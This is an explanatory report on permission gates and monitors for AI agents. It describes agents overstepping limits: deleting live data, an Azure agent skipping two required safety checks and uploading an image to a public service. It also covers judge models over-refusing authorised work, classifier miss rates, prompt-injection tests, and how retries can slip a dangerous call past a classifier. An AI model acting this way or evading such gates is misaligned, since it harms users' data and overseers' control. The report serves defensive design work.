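The classifier does not receive the results of the agent's calls or the agent's own commentary, which might sway it toward a bad decision. When Anthropic added both, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

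The drawback is that the classifier doesn't receive the results of lookups. Suppose a user asks an agent to drop the old "orders" database. The agent first queries the server, and the result shows that this is the production server and that 300 customers are connected. The agent overlooks this and proposes the deletion. The classifier receives the user's request, the query and the `DROP DATABASE` command, but not the result that should have stopped the deletion.

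By August 2026, Anthropic was supplying some of these facts. The classifier now receives the repository's current status before a Git command that could discard unsaved work, and the gate checks whether a push's destination is public, private or trusted. Lookups like these let the target's state raise the risk class without opening the classifier to every tool result. Anthropic's list of improvements includes no equivalent for databases or cloud volumes, where PocketOS and Replit's user lost their data.

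Missing context matters most when the user's request is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that stated a clear goal but left out which targets to change, how widely, or at what risk. Among the 253 resulting actions that changed something, auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). One reason is that 36.8% of the actions were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier.

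The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did review. It missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. It was about as likely to block a harmless action as a dangerous one, so its verdicts gave almost no information about which actions were dangerous.

Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately used ambiguous requests. Their test also predates Anthropic's changes to the classifier. Serdar and Mertayak (2026) point out in *SteerBench-Work*, a study of how models judge proposed actions, that holding back can be right when it is unclear what the user authorised, so some of the false positives may be reasonable. But an agent is also most likely to pick the wrong target when a request is ambiguous, so the 17% figure is a poor guide to that kind of mistake.

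### What if the judge knows the effects?

Wu and colleagues built a gate, Caper, that finds out what a command does by running it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's container (an isolated environment that holds the project), runs the command there with the network off, and records which files changed and which connections the command attempted. A separate model reads a short report of these effects and decides whether to allow the command. If it does, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

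To test it, the researchers wrote 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should have left alone. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request, the same command and a safe version of the tool. They gave the same approving model different amounts of information:

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
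|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the effects observed in the trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

With no approver, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. An approver with only the text could still prevent most of the harm, but it did so by blocking most of the harmless twins too. Predicted effects reduced the harm further without helping the approver recognise a safe tool. Observed effects did both. (The gap between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks, too few to conclude that prediction prevents more harm.)

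The effects report didn't make up for a weak approver. When Wu and colleagues gave the report to a less capable approver, its false alarms fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

The researchers also ran existing gates on the same tasks. Harm still occurred in 69.6% of the dangerous tasks with the rule-based checker CARE and in 62.7% with auto mode. The researchers used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so the auto mode figure isn't the error rate of Anthropic's product. The twins were also designed so that a judge reading only the text couldn't tell them apart. On a broader set of 682 coding tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% to 18.8% of tasks with the gates that judged from text, compared with 19.7% with no approval and 6.7% with Caper.

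A trial run works only for effects that stay inside the container. An agent can't do a trial run of a payment, and if the container were connected to the live "orders" database, the trial run would delete the real orders. For targets like these, a gate has to look up the target's state instead.

### OpenAI's auto-review

The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex does receive the results of relevant calls, so in the "orders" example it would probably see the server's reply. OpenAI says the reviewer can also run its own checks but rarely does.

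Because the reviewer weighs an action's risk against the user's authorisation, it may approve deleting a shared folder that the user named but refuse if the agent picked the folder itself. A separate call to the model GPT-5.4 Thinking made these decisions when Trębacz and colleagues reported the following results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox | 99.1% approved |
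| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% refused |
| Synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% refused |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | At least one action refused in 96.1% of runs |

The approval rate measures convenience more than safety. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on requests that OpenAI's staff had already approved, so a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. If some of the staff's approvals were mistakes, some of the reviewer's refusals (0.9% of requests) may have been correct. The rate does show that the reviewer rarely interrupts work, and sessions stopped for a human about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

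The reviewer missed 9.7% of the overeager actions and auto mode missed 17%, but these figures can't rank the products because OpenAI generated its cases artificially and Anthropic collected its cases from real sessions. The 99.3% covers only attacks that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly allowed the missed cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. MonitoringBench is also a generous test, because a run counts as caught even if the reviewer flags a problem only after an earlier harmful action has gone through.

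These rates exclude actions inside the sandbox, which the reviewer never receives. Wu and colleagues left auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tasks happened inside the workspace.

### Do people judge better?

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in Anthropic's first count, and 97% by August 2026. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% were harmless. Codex's reviewer approves an even larger share. To find out whether users are careless, researchers need to know how many requests were dangerous and how many of those users refused.

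Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of the individual prompts. So users read some of what they are asked to approve. The gap is weak evidence about how well they spot danger, because a user may reject a plan after changing their mind or because they dislike the design.

Anthropic's controlled study is more informative. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing harmful. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), and auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). The published totals give this breakdown:

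| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and auto mode had both judged every command, and either could have stopped it, they would have caught 943 instead of 937, because the testers rarely noticed what auto mode missed. The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

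This is good evidence that routine prompts are a weak safeguard, but the exact gap is harder to apply to real work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad approval would not have harmed them, and a developer whose own database is at stake may check more carefully. But the test commands were clearly dangerous, and many real ones look ordinary. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used or how many harmless prompts the testers refused. It also has a commercial interest in the result.

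Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. In May and June 2026, it had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, rating how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. The users had agreed to this use of their data. Harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, which the user hadn't explicitly asked for, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or their caution.

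Human reviewers can fall into the same habit without time pressure. When Sufi reviewed the tool registry, he gave only the first nine of his 148 ratings one at a time and approved the other 139 in batches. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, but Waghmare and Sufi say that this match rate measures neither accuracy nor independent agreement. They had proposed a three-person study of agreement but didn't carry it out.

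*SteerBench-Work* gives somewhat better evidence of how much careful reviewers agree. Three raters judged whether proposed workplace actions should go ahead, and their majority verdict matched the benchmark's own labels in 87.7% of cases. Their agreement with one another was 0.69 by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Some of the remaining errors in any test of a gate may therefore be disagreements about the right answer.

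### The agent as its own judge

The acting agent often knows more about the target than anyone else, because it made the lookups and received every result. Trębacz and colleagues still give the decision to a separate agent, because training rewards the acting agent for finishing the task, which pushes it to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle.

Agents carrying out tasks go too far when instructions are vague. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 kinds of task in running and maintaining software. Serdar and Mertayak based the tasks on documented incidents and risks, including GitLab's deletion of its production database in 2017, and varied how clearly the request identified the target and the scope. Fixed checks recorded what each agent changed. They report that between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary.

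Showing an agent the effects of its own commands helps only partly, because the agent can usually repair a problem it notices but sometimes doesn't act. Wu and colleagues tested this on their 102 dangerous tasks with YoloFS, a file system built by other researchers that summarizes what changed after each command and leaves the agent to undo any mistakes. The agent undid something in 66 runs, and only 3 of these ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

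Wu and colleagues conclude that the judgement must come from outside the agent and before the changes become permanent. Caper left 7.8% of tasks harmed, compared with 35.3% when the agent judged itself. But Caper's approver was also a different model from the agent, so its ability, and not only its independence, may explain the difference. The less capable separate approver left 33.3% of tasks harmed even with the effects report, hardly better than the agent alone. Independence may well matter, but these results are clearer evidence that the quality of the judge does.

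The timing argument has better support. An agent can restore a file after reading the summary, but it can't take back a password that a script has already sent.

When models only have to judge an action, they tend to err in the opposite direction, towards caution. *SteerBench-Work* contains 106 workplace scenarios, each stopped just before an action. The model receives the request, the proposed action and the evidence, and decides whether the action should proceed. Across 30 combinations of models and settings, the models wrongly held back 28.1% of the authorised actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of the unsafe ones.

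In one scenario, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients, although a legal review has found the calculation method unlawful. All 30 judges correctly held the action back. In a paired scenario, the agent is about to send one notice, and signed checks confirm the legal basis, the recipient's eligibility and due process. Only 6 of the 30 judges let it proceed. The others seem to have reacted to the similarity to a known scandal and given too little weight to the checks that resolved the risk.

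Serdar and Mertayak found the same tendency when they replaced their labels with the raters' majority verdicts. The 1.0% is still too optimistic an estimate for live gates, because the scenarios draw on public incidents that the models may have seen in training, and each scenario supplies the decisive evidence. A gate that raises risk classes on suspicion needs a judge that also accepts good evidence that a target is harmless. Otherwise, the gate will hold up much of the routine work.

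### Is a model's verdict a guarantee?

When Anthropic launched auto mode, Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that AI-based protection against prompt injection is non-deterministic, so it may block an attack once and miss the same kind of attack later. He preferred a sandbox that restricts files and network connections with fixed rules.

The companies largely concede that classifiers can't guarantee safety. Anthropic tells users that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this class of system to provide deterministic guarantees. Testers at both companies and outside researchers have found that classifiers can be misled into approving actions they should block. Anthropic argues that an imperfect classifier is still worth having if the user would otherwise approve everything or turn off the permission prompts.

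By August, Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he noted that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Cat Wu of Anthropic had told him that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack" and that the risks were much lower than with an average human reviewer. Willison asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

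The evidence for that claim comes mainly from a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so the result is better evidence about the models than about the gate. The 720 attempts were also 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, which is weaker evidence than 720 different attacks. OpenAI's figures from the same test are more useful for judging what a reviewer adds. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with auto-review, though OpenAI has since released a new version.

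A second outside test gave less certain results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had shared some of these attacks with Anthropic between the two rounds. However, the stronger version also caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed in a set Anthropic had never received, so the improvement wasn't limited to the shared examples.

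Willison is right to prefer fixed limits where they are possible. A sandbox with no route to the live database protects it however badly the agent or the classifier misjudges a command. But a sandbox only limits what the agent can reach, so it can't distinguish a Makefile that deletes old build files from one that deletes the source code, and it doesn't help when the task requires access to the live database. Someone or something still has to judge those cases, with error rates like the ones above.

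## What should follow from a high risk class?

After a gate assigns a high risk class, it still has to select a response. It can refuse the call or ask a human, but several less disruptive responses remove most of the risk from some actions and none from others.

### Seven responses, in order of cost

| Response | Main cost | Actions it suits | Effect on disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the call and log it | Time to read the log | Reading public data; edits with an exact undo | None beforehand; the log shows what leaked |
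| Preview it without effect | One extra call | Bulk changes; deletions by pattern | Useful if someone checks the recipient and the content |
| Save the earlier state, then run it | Storage and a short wait | Edits to files and records | None |
| Delay the deletion, or move the data to a bin | Storage until the delay ends | Deleting files, volumes and accounts | None |
| Refuse, and let the agent find another way | A retry | Actions with a safer substitute, such as a force-push | Prevents it |
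| Ask a human, who receives the exact target | A person's attention | Payments, outside messages, large losses on live systems | Prevents it if the person notices the problem |
| Require two people | Two people's attention, and a longer wait | Deleting a live system's backups or encryption keys; very large payments | As for one person, with a second chance to notice |

Saved copies and delayed deletions don't protect against disclosure because they only keep data available to its owner, and a leak does harm by giving the data to someone else. Holding an outgoing email for a minute does help, because cancelling the message before it is sent prevents the disclosure.

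Refusing an action is stricter than asking a person to approve it, but usually takes less time, since the agent spends a few seconds on another attempt and nobody has to stop work. A question is useful only if it contains the facts that decide the answer. "Delete orders-data?" gives an engineer almost nothing to check, while "Delete `vol-31`, which has a staging tag but is in use by a live machine?" points to the problem. A second approver adds little if both people receive the same poor description, because they will probably miss the same mistakes.

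Waghmare and Sufi suggest a response for each of their five levels. At R0 (no effect), the agent acts freely. At R1 (restorable), it acts and then notifies someone. At R2 (compensable), it asks first or draws on a budget that a human approved in advance. At R3 (hard to recover), it asks about every action. At R4 (irreversible), it never acts on its own, although a human can still authorise the action.

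This policy depends only on recoverability. An agent would need permission to permanently delete its own scratch file because nobody could restore it, even though nobody would miss it. A gate therefore also needs a measure of severity, so that agents don't have to ask permission for losses that don't matter.

Saving the earlier state removed very few pauses in the recorded benchmark runs. Only 59 of about 12,000 calls added text to a file, and 15 of those met the conditions for relying on a saved copy. Fourteen of the 15 were in runs that contained planted instructions, so the pauses in harmless runs fell by one, from 1,904 to 1,903. A coding agent, which edits files constantly, might benefit much more.

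### When is a question worth asking?

The comparison between a two-minute check and a 6,000-minute recovery, which justified raising a class on suspicion, follows a general rule. A gate should ask a human when the chance of an error times the loss exceeds the cost of asking:

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the call is a mistake, L is the loss if the mistaken call runs, and c is the cost of the interruption. Suppose that 1 in 500 of an agent's proposals to drop a database is a mistake, and that a review takes two minutes of an engineer's time. These figures are invented, and they are the same for every target:

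| Target | Loss if the call is a mistake | Expected loss per call | Worth a two-minute question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy | 10 minutes to copy it again | 0.02 minutes | No |
| Live database, no backup | 6,000 minutes of reconstruction | 12 minutes | Yes |
| Live database, tested backup from 2 a.m. | 480 minutes to restore it and re-enter later orders | 0.96 minutes | No, but it is close |

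The change in the target's state alone raises the expected loss from a hundredth of the cost of a review to six times that cost. The command, the error rate and the cost of a review are the same in both cases.

The backup lowers the expected loss for the live database just enough that the gate doesn't need to ask for approval. But if 1 in 200 proposals were mistakes, the expected loss would be 2.4 minutes and the gate should ask. Few firms know their agents' error rate that precisely, so asking is safer whenever the result is close.

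If the engineer catches only a share q of the mistakes, the condition becomes p × q × L > c. Anthropic's paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, a question about the live database with no backup saves 12 × 0.17 = 2.04 minutes early in a session, barely more than the two minutes it takes, and only 0.6 minutes later on. An engineer guarding their own employer's data would probably do better than the testers. But if attention falls as prompts accumulate, a needless question about a test copy wastes more than two minutes, because it also makes the engineer less likely to catch a mistake at the next question about a live system.

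When a question isn't worth the time it takes, the gate can still do something other than run the call unchanged. It should choose the response that minimizes the time spent on it plus the expected loss that remains. Suppose a fresh backup takes one minute and would cut the loss on the live database to the 60 minutes needed to restore it. The total is then 1 + 60/500 = 1.12 minutes, compared with two minutes for even a perfect reviewer. A backup wouldn't reduce the loss from a payment to a stranger or a leaked file.

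### Auto mode: refuse and continue

According to Anthropic, when Claude Code's auto mode blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer path and not work around the block.

The user normally takes over after 3 consecutive refusals, or 20 in total. If the agent is running unattended and has no way to ask a user, the process ends instead.

A limit is necessary because every new attempt gives the classifier another chance to miss. If it missed 17% of dangerous attempts, the rate in Anthropic's test on real cases, and each attempt were independent, an agent that kept trying would get a dangerous call through within three attempts 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The true figure is probably lower, since a classifier that has flagged one dangerous command is likely to flag a similar one. The limit of 20 covers an agent whose refused calls are spread out among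 permitted ones.

Refusing an action works best when the agent has a safer alternative. For example, an agent that can't force-push to a shared branch can push its work to a new one. But if the user wants the live database deleted, no safer command will do that, and repeated refusals only delay asking the human.

### Azure SRE Agent: a human before every change

Microsoft uses a simpler and stricter rule for its Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in live cloud services. The agent can read logs and settings freely, needs human approval for every change, and can't delete anything.

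One of Microsoft's own failures shows why an agent's authority to act isn't enough. The agent had instructions to run five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine (shutting it down and releasing its hardware). After the third check, the logging service became unavailable. The agent recalled a past case in which deallocation had been safe and went ahead without the last two checks. The approval policy didn't cover the route it used. A gate that assumes the worst about unknown facts would have stopped the call if the call had passed through it.

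Human approval of changes wouldn't have prevented a second failure either. The agent needed to read a screenshot and had no tool for it, so it uploaded the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. It was a test image, but a customer's data could have leaked the same way. Microsoft now blocks outgoing connections by default, at a point that the agent can't modify. It also keeps real credentials out of the agent's environment and gives the agent a substitute that works for one operation at one destination and then expires.

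Microsoft considers its approval rule safe but too blunt, because restarting a disposable test machine requires the same approval as restarting one that customers depend on. It is building a guard that scores each change by the operation, the target, and whether the evidence for the change is current and corroborated. Low-risk changes with good evidence would run unattended, while changes with critical targets or doubtful evidence would go to a human. Microsoft would still require human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences.

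The company calls this the least settled part of its design and publishes no error rates for it, so its account doesn't show that the new guard can safely replace the approvals. The account is still useful evidence of how a large operator limits an agent on live systems.

### STRATUS: undoing a failed repair

A system can also let the agent act first and reverse whatever makes matters worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe such a system for repairing cloud services without human approval. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it, attempt a repair and undo the repair if it fails. Each attempt is a transaction:

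1. The repair agent records the state of the system. No other agent may change the system until the attempt is over.
2. It runs at most 20 commands. Every command that changes something must have an undo. The software refuses destructive commands that lack one, or converts them. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.
3. It calculates how badly the system is doing, as a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service agreements and unhealthy machines. A complete outage counts as infinitely bad.
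4. If this severity score is no higher than before the attempt, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses the logged changes, starting with the most recent.

Each finished attempt either leaves the score no higher than before or is undone, so a series of attempts can't end with a higher score than the original fault had. This holds only if the undo is exact and nobody else changes the system in the meantime.

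Chen and colleagues tested how much the undo contributes on 13 repair problems from the benchmark AIOpsLab, using the model GPT-4o:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo after a failure, then try again | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| Try again without undoing anything | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |

Retrying alone solved only one more problem than a single attempt, while undoing the failed repair before retrying solved seven more. The best rival agent with the same model solved six. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the gap between the two ways of retrying supports the researchers' explanation that failed repairs leave a system harder to fix.

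The results on a second benchmark, ITBench, are less convincing. STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems there, but in eight problems it exploited a quirk of the simulation, where restarting the affected components made the faults disappear. The researchers acknowledge that restarting may not fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

Kang and colleagues, who built POLAR to look for a way to undo a call before it runs, object that people can audit STRATUS's rollback only after the event. The objection is partly fair, because although STRATUS rejects commands that have no undo before they run, nobody finds out whether a particular undo works until something has gone wrong. Chen and colleagues concede that a perfect undo is difficult when changes involve outside systems, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands. The severity score wouldn't reliably catch those commands, because losing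 an archive that nobody is using triggers no alert and leaves every machine healthy.

### What official guidance asks for

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) explicitly lists irreversible actions among those that need human approval. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to require approval for:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare;
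- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's task;
- anything the user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

IMDA wants approval requests to be short and to make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require the approver to write down a reason. If the system can't reach anyone to approve an action, it should refuse the action by default.

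Organisations should also track how often approvers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate or very fast answers may mean that people are approving without reading, though a low rejection rate may also mean that the agent rarely errs. Occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request, as Anthropic did with its testers, would help distinguish between the two.

IMDA's list covers types of action, so someone following it literally would ask for approval before permanently deleting even a scratch copy. But in one of IMDA's case studies, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, lets users relax the approval settings for prototype projects that have no production credentials, and recommends stricter settings where the agent can reach live infrastructure or secrets. It also explains complicated commands and their side effects in plain language.

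Another of IMDA's case studies shows how much depends on what counts as reversible. The automation company Dayos sorts internal IT requests into three tiers by severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step:

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
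| 2 | 30% | Corrections to how systems exchange data | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes | Nothing |

Dayos treats every action in the lowest tier as reversible. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor keeps whatever they read, even after the password is reset again. Asking the user to confirm doesn't prevent this, because the impostor is the one confirming, and an audit two weeks later may come too late. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access and credentials at R3, where a human approves every one.

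Other governments give broader advice. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, lists six issuing agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the guidance as calling for human approval "where the cost of error is high", with system resets, network egress (data leaving the network) and the deletion of critical records as examples. This is close to the cost rule but leaves out the chance of an error. The word "critical" also makes the need for approval depend on the target, and the network egress example covers disclosure.

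In July, ASD (2026) repeated the advice to keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. In August, ASD (2026) advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The *Agentic AI addendum* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) concentrates on recovery and calls for a way to halt an agent quickly, roll back its changes and restore the last known safe state. That is sound advice for a damaged database, but a rollback can't recall data that has already left the system, and a crude one can erase other people's later work.

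### Does an undo make people careless?

A critic might object that good undo mechanisms encourage firms to check their agents less, so the agents make more mistakes, and that these mistakes harm outsiders before anyone reverses them.

Designers relax some checks because the actions can be undone. Auto mode exempts edits inside a project partly because version control can reverse them. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, saving copies removed some of the gate's pauses, nearly all of them in runs with planted instructions, although the gate still paused every attack action the researchers had been able to identify. Neither example shows that the ability to undo actions made people careless.

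STRATUS shows how a failed action can harm outsiders even when it is later undone. In one example, a failed repair raises the severity score from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. Chen and colleagues count this as no visible worsening because the other agents never receive the intermediate scores, but a customer trying to use the service before the undo could notice the difference.

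Agents and people will make mistakes whether or not an undo exists, which is the best reply to the concern about carelessness. Removing the undo would make each mistake more damaging, and in the AIOpsLab test it also left more faults unrepaired. The danger comes from dropping other checks because an untested undo exists. Waghmare and Sufi say that an undo command alone doesn't justify letting an agent act on its own. Besides their conditions for exact restoration, they require a verified way to restore the state and protection for later work.

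Vanlightly adds that the agent that caused the damage may be a poor choice to repair it, since the misunderstanding behind the mistake can also spoil the repair. He favours recovery systems that don't depend on the agent. STRATUS partly fits this advice, because its undo agent works through the list of changes mechanically and doesn't decide which ones to reverse.

An undo can't remove the harm that outsiders suffer before it takes effect, but a gate can include that harm in the expected loss. Suppose that, even with a fresh backup, dropping the live database by mistake would waste five minutes for each of 300 customers, or 1,500 minutes in total. The expected loss after the backup then rises from 0.12 minutes to 3.12. Asking takes two minutes, so the gate should ask, although the shop's own losses alone wouldn't justify it.
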